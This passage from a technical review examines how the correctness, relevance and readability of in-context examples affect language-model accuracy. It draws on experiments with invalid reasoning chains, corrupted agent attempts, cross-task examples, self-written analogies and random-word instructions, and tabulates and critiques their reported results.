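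One of their examples asks how many chocolates two sisters have left if they start with 32 and 42 and eat 35. The valid version adds 32 and 42 to get 74, then subtracts 35 to get 39. The invalid version subtracts 32 from 42 to get 10, adds 35 to get 45, then subtracts 6, a number that isn't in the question, to get 39. The researchers rewrote all eight arithmetic examples by hand in this way. Seven of the eight still end with the correct answer, so the prompt is less misleading overall than its reasoning alone.

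They tested text-davinci-002, an early version of GPT-3.5, on 800 school math word problems from GSM8K and on the 125 questions of Bamboogle, which require combining two facts. For comparison, they gave the model the same examples with answers but no reasoning. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K and F1 scores on Bamboogle.

| Reasoning in the examples | GSM8K | Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.4 | 20.6 |
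| Valid | 48.5 | 45.2 |
| Invalid, but about the question | 39.5 | 39.4 |
| Numbers or names that don't match the question | 27.5 | 34.0 |
| Wording that doesn't match the question | 32.8 | 29.4 |
| Neither matches the question | 11.0 | 23.9 |
| Correct content in a scrambled order | 23.1 | 33.8 |

Wang and colleagues report that examples with invalid reasoning achieved 80% to 90% or more of the performance of examples with valid reasoning. This compares raw scores, and on GSM8K even examples with no reasoning achieved 32% of the valid-reasoning score. Adding valid reasoning raised the GSM8K score by 33.1 points, while adding invalid reasoning raised it by 24.1, or 73% as much. On Bamboogle the figure was 76%. These shares are large, but they leave more room for the validity of the reasoning to matter than the raw scores suggest.

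The two prompts led to different outcomes on 196 of the 800 mathematics problems. The model answered 134 of these correctly only with valid reasoning in the prompt, and 62 only with invalid reasoning. Wang and colleagues take the 62 as further evidence that validity has no strong connection with the quality of the answers. But accuracy was 9 points higher with valid reasoning, with a 95% interval of about plus or minus 3.4, so valid examples clearly helped this model.

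More surprisingly, when the model reached the right answer after seeing invalid examples, the steps it wrote were almost always sound, so it had evidently not copied the faulty logic. Its mistakes were of much the same types as after valid examples. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model had already learned how to solve such problems and that the examples mainly prompted it to write out relevant steps in a sensible order.

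The other rows of the table show that the reasoning in the examples needed to be relevant to the question and in a natural order. In one variant, the chocolate question was paired with a correct calculation about someone growing their hair, using different numbers. This kind of prompt scored 11.0 on GSM8K, worse than giving no reasoning at all. Of the 20 model responses the researchers read, 15 contained reasoning unrelated to the question, often about common subjects such as cats and dogs. Correct steps in a scrambled order also led to much lower scores than invalid reasoning in a natural order.

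The model was sensitive to how the reasoning in each example related to the question above it. When the reasoning in the examples did not address their questions, the model tended not to address the question it was given either. It therefore seems to have responded to more than a general impression of step-by-step text.

More capable models depended less on valid examples. For text-davinci-003, a later version of the same model, invalid reasoning recovered 92% of the gain on GSM8K, though unrelated reasoning still recovered almost nothing. Google's Flan-PaLM scored 63.8% with valid reasoning, 64.4% with invalid reasoning and 64.5% with unrelated reasoning. Google had trained it on worked solutions to these kinds of tasks, so the examples presumably served only as a cue to reason in steps. In a similar test in *Can ChatGPT Defend its Belief in Truth?* (2023), the accuracy of ChatGPT and GPT-4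 barely changed when the examples contained invalid reasoning.

### Broken programs and shuffled actions

AI agents often keep a record of their earlier attempts at a task and read it before trying again. If each attempt has a score, or reward, this resembles reinforcement learning, in which training makes well-rewarded actions more likely. Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, asked whether models use the record in that way or treat past attempts more like ordinary in-context examples.

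They first altered the rewards, which are comparable to labels. Models improved when they could see their past attempts, and they improved about as much with random or missing rewards as with true ones. Reversing the rewards, so that the worst attempts looked best, had only a small effect. None of the differences between true rewards and random or missing ones was statistically significant, but the estimates were not very precise. On MBPP+, a set of short programming problems, the interval for the advantage of true rewards over random ones ran from −4 to +10 percentage points.

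They then damaged the attempts themselves. They gave Qwen-3.5-9B ten past attempts and had it try the task again, either on MBPP+ or in ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of school science experiments. The MBPP+ score is the share of tests the program passed, and a serious mistake in ScienceWorld can lower the score to −100.

| Attempts in the prompt | MBPP+ | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts at the same task | 0.250 | −32.5 |
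| Attempts from a run with growing memory | 0.245 | −42.2 |
| The same run, with lines or actions shuffled | 0.243 | −38.6 |
| The same run, with attempts spliced together | 0.251 | −39.7 |
| The same run, with a random token inserted | 0.242 | – |
| Attempts at a different task | 0.122 | −43.0 |
| Random code or actions | 0.102 | −68.2 |

Programs that would not run were about as useful as the originals, and so were action sequences in a nonsensical order, such as moving an object without first selecting it. Kwon and colleagues conclude that the model relied on the surface form of the attempts rather than their meaning, as long as they were real attempts at the right task.

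The conclusion about surface form goes too far, because the damaged attempts kept most of their useful content. One random token can stop a program from running, but a reader can still see how it works. The spliced program printed in the paper mixes lines from two solutions to the same problem. It doesn't run, but it still contains the formula needed to solve the problem. In the shuffled ScienceWorld sequence, the first and last actions stayed in place and the others still named the right objects. Kwon and colleagues themselves suggest that the model benefits from recognising the correct actions, whatever their order.

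The comparison has no score for a prompt without any attempts, so the recovered gain can't be calculated. In ScienceWorld, attempts at a different task did about as well as the model's own history at the right one, which is weak support for the claim that the attempts must come from the right task. The evidence is much better in programming, where switching tasks halved the score.

Another experiment shows that the model did use the content of the attempts. The researchers generated 500 programs for each kind of prompt and counted how many had the same structure as one of the ten stored attempts. When the model saw only the problem, 16.3% matched by coincidence, compared with 34.3% when it also saw the attempts without rewards. Telling the model that every attempt had scored zero reduced the proportion only from 30.5% to about 27%, and telling it to try something different hardly reduced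 it. A model can therefore copy a great deal from examples even when their quality has little effect on its output.

### Correct examples that do harm

Qiu and colleagues used edited film reviews in which "I can say this film is wonderful" might become "I can't say this film is wonderful", with the label changed to match so that the example stayed correct. These edits had large effects in some models, which suggests that those models took more from their examples than layout and labels.

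The table gives accuracy on ordinary reviews when all 32 examples were replaced. The starting scores given earlier for Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B come from the paper's main text, but its detailed results list them as the scores with no examples. Both models did slightly better with the original examples, so replacing them reduced accuracy by a little more than the difference from those starting scores.

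| Model | No examples | Original examples | Edited examples, correct labels | Neutral facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 96.4% | 100.0% | 56.9% | 85.6% |
| Llama-2-13B | 98.2% | 100.0% | 97.3% | 95.8% |
| Llama-2-70B | 97.3% | 100.0% | 87.6% | 99.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2% | 98.9% | 66.0% | 95.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Gemma-4-2B | 100.0% | 99.8% | 83.2% | 100.0% |
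| Gemma-4-31B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 99.1% | 100.0% | 92.1% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 92.0% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.4% | 100.0% |

The neutral facts were a control for the effect of removing the film reviews, and they did less harm than the edited examples in most models. Larger models generally lost less accuracy with the edited examples, although Llama-2-70B lost more than Llama-2-13B. Many models scored 100% with no examples, so adding examples could not improve their scores.

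The likely explanation is that the edited examples fit more than one rule. A model could label the sentiment of the whole sentence, or it could find a word such as "wonderful" and give the opposite label. Both rules give the right label for "I can't say this film is wonderful", but they give different labels to an ordinary review that calls a film wonderful. Qiu and colleagues similarly suggest that a prompt full of negations may lead the model to treat reversal as part of the task. A few unedited examples would rule out the reversal rule, and including them seemed to help. Llama-2-7B's accuracy was 56.9% with all 32 examples edited, 80.3% with 24 edited and 95.0% with 16.

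The original examples also reduced accuracy on edited test sentences. Llama-2-7B scored 93.6% on these sentences with no examples, 48.0% with original examples and 88.7% with edited ones. The original examples were perhaps misleading because a model can label them correctly without taking negation into account. But edited examples reduced Qwen3.5-2B's accuracy on edited sentences from 39.2% to 15.8%. This is far below chance, which suggests that the model used the wording of the sentences but matched it to the wrong labels.

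These results are compatible with the finding that random labels have little effect. Labels assigned at random to ordinary reviews don't consistently support any rule, so a model may rely on what it already associates with "positive" and "negative". The edited examples do consistently support a rule, but it fails on the test questions. Both the model's prior knowledge and the prompt can affect the answer, and the correctness of the examples alone is a poor guide to which will have more influence.

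Less artificial changes to the examples can also reduce accuracy. Qiu and colleagues added irrelevant facts to logical reasoning examples and shuffled the premises, but left the reasoning and answers unchanged. On hard problems, Llama-3.1-8B scored 53.0% with no examples, 57.8% with clean examples and 51.9% with the altered ones. Llama-3.1-70B scored 69.7% with the altered examples, down from 75.0% with clean ones but still well above its 58.3% with none. On harder mathematics problems, adding irrelevant numbers to the examples reduced Llama-2-7B's accuracy from 50.5% to 28.2%, but did not reduce that of the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions.

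Correct, unedited examples can mislead a model if they look too much like the question. *From Harm to Help* (2025) describes models that copied steps, and sometimes the conclusion, from a worked example that shared much of its wording with the new problem. One example asked for the digits 1 to 8 to be arranged into two four-digit numbers as close together as possible, and its solution split the digits into two groups that each added up to about 18. The new problem used the same digits but asked for divisibility by 22. The model reused the two groups of 18 without working through the rules for divisibility. If the number uses each digit once, divisibility by 11 does require two sums of 18, so the case is better evidence of copying than of harm.

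## Correct examples taken from a different task

Correct examples can still be irrelevant if they solve a different kind of problem from the question. Researchers have tested this with problems that models wrote for themselves, examples borrowed from other datasets, and recordings of robot movements. In some cases these examples gave most of the benefit of examples from the same task, but in others the model failed almost completely.

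### Problems a model writes for itself

In analogical prompting, the user supplies no examples and instead asks the model to recall a few related problems, solve them, and then solve the given problem, all in one response. Yasunaga, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Analogical Reasoners*, modelled the method on how people draw on problems they have solved before. In one of their questions, a crew of six shares three fish and three steak meals at random, and the model has to find the probability that both pilots get fish. GPT-3.5 first wrote and solved three problems about drawing coloured balls or marbles from a container. It then applied the same method to the meals and got 3/6 × 2/5 = 1/5.

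On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 scored 75.0% with the question alone, 75.8% when also told to think step by step, and 77.8% with examples it had written itself. On MATH, the corresponding scores were 33.0%, 33.9% and 37.3%. The gains were larger on five reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, where the average was 48.2% with the question alone, 53.0% with step-by-step reasoning, and 60.2% with self-written examples.

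The model's examples were often flawed. Yasunaga and colleagues read its responses to 50 mathematics questions it had answered correctly and 50 it had answered incorrectly. The examples were both relevant and correct in 35 of the responses with correct answers and 28 of those with wrong answers. Good examples may have helped, but the difference is small for 100 responses, and a model probably also writes good examples more often when the question is easy.

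### Relevant and random problems

Qin and colleagues tested whether the recalled problems had to be related to the question. They changed only a few words of the prompt, so that it asked for either relevant problems or one of the irrelevant kinds described earlier. The table gives GPT-3.5's accuracy. The mathematics scores are averages over three samples of 500 questions from each dataset, and the last column covers the same five BIG-Bench tasks.

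| Problems the model wrote | GSM8K | MATH | Mathematics average | Five reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 71.5% | 33.3% | 52.4% | 63.2% |
| "Not applicable" | 75.5% | 36.1% | 55.8% | 61.9% |
| Random, same type | 75.1% | 36.3% | 55.7% | 60.4% |
| Random, any other type | 76.3% | 34.1% | 55.2% | 56.4% |
| Biology | 75.3% | 34.6% | 54.9% | 61.7% |

In mathematics, every kind of irrelevant problem worked better than relevant ones, and two Llama models showed the same pattern on GSM8K. On the other reasoning tasks, relevant problems worked best. Qin and colleagues concluded that language models can't always reason by analogy, and that relevance was not the key factor in mathematics.

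They didn't include a zero-shot test, because Yasunaga and colleagues had already found that self-written examples did better. Without one, the mathematics results are hard to interpret. If the earlier zero-shot score of 75.0% on GSM8K still applied, the irrelevant problems raised it by at most 1.3 points and the relevant ones lowered it by 3.5, so the relevant problems gave no benefit for the irrelevant ones to reproduce. OpenAI may have changed the model between the two studies. Still, relevant problems scored 6 points lower on GSM8K than they had for Yasunaga and colleagues, so the surprising result may come more from unusually poor relevant examples than from good irrelevant ones.

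The five reasoning tasks are a better test, because examples clearly helped there. Relevant problems added about 10 points to the earlier step-by-step score of 53.0%. Biology problems produced about 85% of that gain, but random problems of any other type produced only about a third. Nothing in the study explains why biology problems helped so much more than other irrelevant ones.

### Relevant examples were more often wrong

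The examples in the prompts differed in accuracy as well as relevance. For a hard question about number bases, a relevant example is likely to be another hard number-base problem, which the model may solve incorrectly, while a random example is more likely to be easy. Qin and colleagues checked 50 examples of each kind for MATH and found that the model had solved 62% of the relevant problems correctly, compared with 72% of the "not applicable" ones and 86% of the random mathematics problems.

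To separate relevance from correctness, the researchers used the examples from the model's responses as ordinary in-context examples in new prompts. One version kept the model's answers, another replaced them with GPT-4's answers, most of which were correct, and a third replaced them with random numbers.

| Dataset | Answers in the examples | Relevant | "Not applicable" | Random mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
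| GSM8K | GPT-3.5's own | 71.2% | 73.8% | 72.0% |
| GSM8K | GPT-4's | 75.2% | 75.6% | 75.6% |
| GSM8K | Random numbers | 70.0% | 72.0% | 68.4% |
| MATH | GPT-3.5's own | 37.0% | 39.8% | 39.2% |
| MATH | GPT-4's | 44.4% | 41.2% | 40.0% |
| MATH | Random numbers | 36.0% | 38.0% | 37.8% |

With GPT-4's answers, relevant examples went from last place to first on MATH, gaining 7.4 points while the other two kinds gained 1.4 and 0.8. Qin and colleagues took the table as evidence that accuracy matters rather than relevance. For MATH, a better reading is that relevant examples help most as long as they are correct. The relevant examples' lead of 3 or 4 points isn't conclusive, though, because with 500 questions the interval around it could be as wide as plus or minus 6. On GSM8K, the three kinds of example were level.

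Qin and colleagues also had the model write a set of random mathematics problems and a set of random biology problems, checked them by hand, and used each set unchanged for every question. Accuracy averaged 56.3% over the two datasets with the mathematics problems and 56.4% with the biology problems, which they took as further evidence against the importance of relevance. But accuracy with the biology set was 2.2 points higher on GSM8K and 1.9 points lower on MATH. Two of the five biology problems also involved calculation. One was to find the probability that crossing two plants gives white flowers, and the solution to the other multiplied 10 fish by 2⁶ to get 640. All five included an explained solution with the final answer in a box, as the mathematics prompts required, so a biology prompt could still demonstrate much of what the task needed.

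Writing an example may help a model regardless of what the example is about. Gwak, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Not the Example, but the Process*, had models write and solve a related problem before answering, or read a self-written problem already in the prompt. On MATH, GPT-4o scored 33.3% with the question alone, 37.9% when it wrote the problem in the same response, and 32.6% when it only read one. When it read the same problems it had written in the 37.9% condition, it scored only 33.7%. On GSM8K, writing 50 random characters gave Llama-3.3-70B nearly half of the small gain it got from writing a problem.

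The scores in these tests were low because the models did not reason step by step. When Gwak and colleagues allowed such reasoning, having the model write an example added only about one point, so some of the earlier benefit may have come from writing more text before answering. All the main prompts used by Qin and colleagues made the model write and solve problems, and any benefit from doing so would have made the results for relevant and irrelevant examples more similar. The evidence for such a benefit is mixed, because Yasunaga and colleagues found that examples worked about as well when the model wrote them separately.

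The general claim that relevance doesn't matter now has little support. When GPT-3.5 wrote its own mathematics examples, asking for irrelevant ones did no harm and avoided some mistakes. Current models solve such problems much more reliably, so they probably gain less from choosing easier but irrelevant examples.

### The same examples for every task

Ye, Hwang and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Effectiveness of Task-Agnostic Prefix Prompt for Instruction Following*, put the same eight examples before every question, whatever the task. Each example had an instruction, an input and an output, and came from a different classification task. One instruction was to decide whether the speaker in a dialogue was the "agent" or the "customer". The 119 test tasks came from other categories and included writing titles and correcting grammar. The researchers scored short answers by the share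 of exact matches, and longer ones by how much wording they shared with a reference answer.

The most detailed tests used 12 of these tasks and the original GPT-3, which OpenAI had not trained to follow instructions. The model scored 29.7 with no examples, 44.2 with the fixed set, 56.7 with four examples of the task itself and 61.7 with eight. The fixed set therefore produced 54% of the gain from four examples of the task and 45% of the gain from eight. Searching other tasks for the examples most similar to each question did no better than using the fixed set.

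Ye and colleagues then corrupted the fixed set one part at a time. Replacing the inputs with random sentences had no effect, but replacing the outputs with random words lowered the score to 38.3. Replacing the instructions with random text lowered it to 31.2, which removed almost all the benefit. Adding back only a sentence listing the permitted answers raised it to 38.9.

Ye and colleagues suggest that the examples demonstrate a link between instruction and answer. In each example, the output is one of the choices listed in the instruction, and they think this leads the model to give more weight to the instruction for the new task. This would explain the surprising finding that classification examples helped even when the new task was to write a longer text. If they are right, the examples demonstrate something the new task requires, even though their subject is unrelated to it.

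The fixed set also helped several models that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, though by less on average. It made two other instruction-trained models worse. One of them, Google's FLAN-T5, copied answers from the fixed set. Ye and colleagues attribute the copying to FLAN-T5's training with in-context examples, which would lead it to treat the eight examples as solved cases of the current task.

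### Borrowed examples and borrowed answers

In *Language Models can Exploit Cross-Task In-context Learning for Data-Scarce Novel Tasks*, Chatterjee, Tanwar and colleagues (2024) used a single example from another task. They combined ten source tasks with five target tasks and put a written definition of both tasks in the prompt. For each question, they chose the source example closest to it in meaning. The table gives average accuracy over the five target tasks, with the recovered gain calculated from these averages.

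| Model | No examples | One example from another task | One example of the target task | Recovered gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 18.4% | 38.1% | 45.2% | 73% |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 47.5% | 56.4% | 65.5% | 49% |
| GPT-3.5 | 69.8% | 72.0% | 74.8% | 45% |

Chatterjee and colleagues report relative improvements of 107%, 18.6% and 3.2%. The 107% gain, for the smallest model, is so large mainly because that model often failed to give a valid answer without an example. It scored between 4% and 8% on three sets of multiple-choice questions, where guessing among four options would score about 25%. On one set, made up of medical exam questions, an example from another task raised its accuracy from 4.2% to between 23% and 33%. That is still close to guessing, so the example seems to have led the model to choose an option without making it much better at choosing the right one.

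The form of the answers also explains some of the worst results. LLaMA-2 13B's accuracy at judging whether financial news was positive, negative or neutral fell from 65.4% to 2.2% when it was given an example of labelling every word in a sentence with its part of speech. Chatterjee and colleagues print a response in which the model wrote a string of part-of-speech tags instead of a sentiment. An example from film reviews, which also have sentiment labels, raised accuracy on the financial news to 72.8%.

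Examples in the same format as the target task did not always help. When Chatterjee and colleagues chose source examples at random instead of by similarity, LLaMA-2 7B did much worse. With examples from a multiple-choice test of common sense, its accuracy fell to zero on four of the five target tasks, including three other multiple-choice tests. Guessing would have scored higher, so the model had presumably stopped giving valid answers, but it isn't clear why.

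*Why does in-context learning fail sometimes?* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2024) found that similarity had mixed effects on GPT-4's performance. On multiple-choice questions, solved questions raised the score more when they were more similar to the test question, and the least similar ones tended to lower it. Six people graded GPT-4's answers to open questions in physics and computing. It did best with no added text and worst with the most relevant text. Li and colleagues suggest that relevant text can restrict a model to one approach.

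However, the two tests also differed in that the multiple-choice prompts contained solved questions, while the open ones mostly contained background information. In the sample question, about the wavelength of an electron, even the "irrelevant" passage briefly described quantum physics. The result is therefore weak evidence about how solved examples from another task affect open questions.

### Copying a robot's movements

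Examples from another task did far more harm in *Similar Is Not Useful* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which studied a model that controls a simulated robot. Before each action, a search program finds the four camera images most like the current view in 20 recorded demonstrations of the task, and gives the model those images and the action that followed each one. Li and colleagues replaced the 20 demonstrations with demonstrations of another task and left everything else unchanged.

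With demonstrations from a different task, the robot's success rate on eight tasks that were new to the model fell from 26.2% to 0.6%. On 12 tasks that developers had used to train the model to work with retrieved demonstrations, the rate fell from 87.9% to 1.7%, so even there the model couldn't fall back on what it had learned. In 400 paired attempts, the robot never succeeded with the wrong demonstrations where it had failed with the right ones. The study doesn't include a test without demonstrations.

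Using demonstrations of the right task mattered much more than choosing the ones that looked most like the scene. On 19 tasks, the robot succeeded in 55.7% of attempts with the five most similar demonstrations and 55.5% with five chosen at random. The five that had worked best in earlier trials raised the rate to 66.4%. When Li and colleagues mixed demonstrations of two tasks that had the same scene but different goals, searching for similar images picked the right task only about half the time.

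### Examples that displace knowledge

Jang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Examples Suppress Scientific Knowledge Recall in LLMs*, found a milder problem in more capable models. They wrote 60 tasks in five sciences. Each task gives some measurements and asks for a quantity that depends on a textbook formula. In one, the model has to use temperature readings to work out how fast an object is cooling, then calculate when it will reach 30°C.

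In one test, GPT-5.2 received ten examples that all used the formula the question needed and gave correct results but no working. In another, it received ten fully worked examples from sibling tasks (other tasks in the same science). The last row of the table is for examples that showed the working for the task itself, which the model could simply follow.

| Examples in the prompt | Economics | Chemistry | Physics | Biology | Geoscience |
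|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.3% | 66.0% | 85.0% | 71.2% | 55.3% |
| Same task, results only | 72.7% | 59.8% | 85.2% | 72.5% | 68.7% |
| Sibling tasks, with working | 77.5% | 62.2% | 85.6% | 69.2% | 66.9% |
| Same task, with working | 99.7% | 98.9% | 99.4% | 99.2% | 98.6% |

Ten correct examples that omitted the working lowered the economics score by almost 16 points. Three other recent models also did worse in economics and better in geoscience. According to Jang and colleagues, the examples led the models to look for patterns in the numbers instead of using known formulas. Without examples, GPT-5.2 used the formula to solve one economics problem and got the correct answer, 1,481.5. With examples, it estimated a value between those in two of them and got 1,544.8. The share of responses that relied on a known formula, as classified by a second model, fell by 6 to 20 points in every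 science.

The change of method explains only part of the drop in economics. About half of the drop came from responses that still used a known formula, whose accuracy fell from 88.3% to 78.2%.

Worked examples from sibling tasks restored about 5 of the 16 points lost in economics and 2 of the 6 lost in chemistry. In both subjects, GPT-5.2 would have done better with no examples. Sibling-task examples recovered 27% of the gain from same-task examples in geoscience, 4% in physics and none in the other three sciences.

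Geoscience may be different because many of the model's mistakes there came from misreading the question. In one problem about how long a particle takes to sink, the model subtracted a "depth shift" that it should have added. With ten examples of the same task, its accuracy on that problem rose from 26% to 100%. Several other geoscience tasks also involve shifts, so worked examples from those tasks could have shown the model how to interpret the term.

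### What foreign examples can supply

What the model still lacks after reading the question may explain these results. LLaMA-2 7B often needed to be shown that it should pick one of the options, and examples from almost any multiple-choice test can show that. The robot needed movements that would achieve a particular goal, which demonstrations of another goal didn't contain. Examples from a different task are therefore most useful when the question identifies the task, the model can already do it, and the missing part is something that many tasks share, such as the form of the answer.

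Jang and colleagues' results show that accuracy can depend heavily on whether the question identifies the task. When they replaced the scientific terms with invented names and kept the mathematics the same, GPT-5.2's accuracy without examples fell from 55–88% to 2.5–14%. Ten examples of the same task raised it to 22–40%. They didn't try sibling tasks in this test, but examples based on other formulas would probably have helped less.

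Examples from a different task can also hurt performance if the model copies what is specific to them, as LLaMA-2 13B did with part-of-speech tags. More capable models may be better at ignoring an unsuitable answer format, but they also need less help with format. GPT-5.2 did worse in economics with ten correct worked examples from the wrong tasks than with no examples.

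## Random words, gibberish and unrelated instructions

Researchers have used random words to test whether a prompt's content matters, but in most of these experiments only part of the prompt was meaningless. Some scrambled the instruction and kept the examples, others scrambled the examples and then trained the model on them, and others surrounded a readable command with gibberish. Much of the difference between their results comes from which parts of the prompt they left intact.

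### Random tokens in training

Zhang and colleagues removed the content of their demonstrations in stages. A standard demonstration had a sentence for each type of name, followed by a statement such as "Obama is PER", where PER means person. The researchers first gave the names wrong labels, then left out the statements, and finally replaced every token with a random one. The table gives F1 scores for the fine-tuned BERT model. CoNLL03 and OntoNotes test the model on finding names, and CoNLL00 on dividing sentences into phrases.

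| Text attached to each input | CoNLL03 | OntoNotes | CoNLL00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.71 | 37.37 | 63.17 |
| Real demonstrations | 46.25 | 40.21 | 70.55 |
| Wrong labels | 46.23 | 39.94 | 70.75 |
| Sentences without labels | 45.74 | 40.29 | 69.94 |
| Random tokens from the whole vocabulary | 41.33 | 39.71 | 69.28 |
| Random tokens from the training sentences | 45.99 | 41.60 | 70.63 |

On CoNLL03, tokens from the whole vocabulary gave 72% of the improvement that real demonstrations gave, and tokens from the training sentences gave 99%. The scores varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 10 points for the model without demonstrations. On OntoNotes, real demonstrations added less than 3 points, so imitations had only a small gain to match.

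The meaningless text needed a certain length, but half of the tokens from the training sentences were enough for 98% of the full version's score. The benefit of real demonstrations shrank quickly with more training data, from 17.5 points with five examples of each type to 6.2 with ten and almost nothing with twenty. On a test set designed to remove easy patterns in names, demonstrations rarely helped. Zhang and colleagues found that demonstrations made the model more confident about superficial patterns it had picked up. This could plausibly help a model trained on about eight sentences, but it has little to do with reading examples.

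### Meaningless instructions beside real examples

Webson and Pavlick's fine-tuned models often learned as quickly with irrelevant or misleading instructions as with proper ones. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. In the zero-shot tests, where the models had seen no labelled cases of the task, models trained to follow instructions still often answered well when the instruction was irrelevant or misleading. However, the input still contained the two sentences, and such a pair suggests a comparison. What the result implies about understanding also depends on how people respond to the same instructions.

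Shivagunde, Lialin and colleagues (2024) ran a larger test with frozen models in *Deconstructing In-Context Learning*. Their full prompt had a task description, four solved examples, and a short question after each input, such as "Which emotion is expressed in this tweet?" They replaced the description and the short questions with the same number of tokens of random words, and left the examples' inputs and labels unchanged. They tested ten models on ten datasets, with 100 test questions from each dataset. The last column gives the improvement from random words as a share of the improvement from real instructions, both measured from the score with examples alone.

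| Model | Examples only | With random-word instructions | With real instructions | Share from random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-xl (1.5B) | 28.1 | 40.4 | 40.7 | 98% |
| GPT-J (6B) | 34.9 | 41.5 | 42.6 | 86% |
| Llama (7B) | 40.8 | 44.5 | 47.4 | 56% |
| Pythia (12B) | 33.7 | 39.3 | 38.9 | 108% |
| OPT (30B) | 38.3 | 40.5 | 45.6 | 30% |
| OPT-IML-Max (30B) | 49.0 | 49.8 | 67.7 | 4% |
| Vicuna (33B) | 48.5 | 50.5 | 61.7 | 15% |
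| OPT (66B) | 38.6 | 42.6 | 45.9 | 55% |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 49.1 | 48.2 | 64.5 | −6% |
| Llama-2-chat (70B) | 48.8 | 52.7 | 63.4 | 27% |

In GPT2-xl, random words worked about as well as real instructions. In Llama-2-70B, they gave no improvement, while real instructions added 15 points. With 1,000 questions, differences of 2 or 3 points could be chance, but the gap between the oldest small models and the strongest ones is much larger. The strongest models also depended more on other parts of the prompt. When Shivagunde and colleagues replaced the inputs in the examples with unrelated web text, Llama-2-70B's score fell by 14 points and GPT2-xl's rose by 1.

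The random words probably helped the weaker models by marking where an answer belongs. When the researchers put random words after the test question but not after the inputs in the examples, every model scored below 2%. Adding them to just one of the four examples as well raised the scores to between 22% and 42%. The scorer accepted only an exact match on classification tasks, so a model had to give the label and nothing else. If the same string appears between every input and its label, it can mark where the label goes, as the arrow does in the film-review prompts, whatever the words mean. Shivagunde and colleagues suggest more broadly that repeated text itself improves performance.

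*Large Language Models Might Not Care What You Are Saying* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result in translation. The researchers grouped real translation examples in the prompt under descriptions of how they had chosen them. This layout improved the model's translations, even when random nouns replaced the meaningful words in the descriptions. The example translations were still correct, so the result is about the value of the descriptions and doesn't show whether the examples were useful.

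### Word salad and a hundred examples

*Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025) is the largest study of scrambled instructions. It covers GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5, with 1.89 million predictions from each. The nine tasks use almost no natural language, to keep the models from relying on what they already know. In one task, the model decides whether a string of zeros and ones has an even number of zeros, and in another, whether "abcabb" occurs in a longer string. Others involve reversed strings, stacks of symbols, paths through graphs and mazes, and the balance in a vending machine. Eight of the nine have two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50% on those.

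In the word-salad condition, de Wynter replaced the task description with nonsense. One sample consists of grammatical sentences with invented nouns, such as "Every zumpus is a shumpus". The examples kept their real inputs and usual labels, and their number varied from 0 to 100. About 5% of the data had deliberately wrong labels, so a model that had learned the rule perfectly would score about 95%.

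With no examples, word salad was close to useless, and some scores were zero. Accuracy rose quickly with more examples. The table compares the best average score across the models for ordinary prompts and for word salad.

| Task | Best ordinary prompt | Best word salad |
|---|---|---|
| Even number of zeros | 80% | 80% |
| Pattern in a string | 94% | 92% |
| Reversed string | 61% | 51% |
| Stack | 73% | 56% |
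| Vending machine, check the balance | 81% | 78% |
| Vending machine, calculate the balance | 16% | 8% |
| Maze, fill a gap in the path | 77% | 74% |
| Maze, check the whole path | 63% | 54% |
| Path through every point of a graph | 89% | 68% |

According to de Wynter, word salad matched ordinary prompts on every task except reversing strings and calculating the balance. Two averages count as a match here if they lie within one standard deviation of each other, and scores varied so much between models that 68% counts as matching 89%. Word salad came within 3 points of ordinary prompts on four tasks and was close to guessing on two others. Some of the larger gaps may instead come from leaving Mixtral out of the ordinary-prompt averages for stacks, reversed strings and graphs.

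The simplest explanation for the four close matches is that the models relied on the examples. The study also tested examples with no description, which is a better comparison than the best ordinary prompt. Averaged over models, tasks and numbers of examples, accuracy was about 53% with a real description, 43% with examples alone and 40% with word salad. The word salad average includes tests with no examples, where it did worst, while the examples-only average has no such tests. The nonsense therefore seems to have added little or nothing to the examples. A score of 92% on a task whose pattern only the examples reveal is evidence that models use examples.

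De Wynter also gives a mathematical reason why the instruction should matter less as examples accumulate. Write Y for the event that the model answers correctly, p for the instruction, e₁ to eₖ for the examples and x for the question. If the parts of the prompt contribute independently, then

P(Y | p, e₁, …, eₖ, x) ∝ P(p | Y) × P(e₁ | Y) × … × P(eₖ | Y) × P(Y) × P(x)

The instruction supplies one factor and each example supplies another, so the instruction is one factor in three when there are two examples and one in 101 when there are 100. This argument assumes that an instruction carries about as much weight as one example. An instruction that states the rule could carry more weight than many examples. The graph task, where word salad peaked 21 points below the best ordinary prompt, may be such a case.

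One of de Wynter's checks is hard to reconcile with learning from examples. GPT-4o averaged 49% with word salad when every example had the same label, compared with 47% when the prompt had shuffled examples of both kinds. Examples that all have one label don't show what separates the two classes, so accuracy should have been lower. Averaging over many tasks and numbers of examples may hide the drop, but the result is a reason not to attribute all of the accuracy in this study to learning.

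### Nonsense inside the reasoning

Scrambling the examples themselves had a very different effect. In another condition, de Wynter included a worked solution in each example and replaced the words of both the solution and the task description with random ones. In the vending-machine task, strings such as "spicy, bitter" and "lorpuses floral" replaced the explanation, but the worked solutions still listed each coin, each purchase and the balance after every step, and still ended with the answer.

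Average accuracy was 23%, half of the 46% with readable reasoning. On the pattern-finding task it was 2%. Choosing at random between the two permitted answers would have scored about 50%, so most responses can't have contained a readable answer. De Wynter attributes the low average to unreadable responses. The models may have continued in the style of the random words without reaching a conclusion, but this is a guess.

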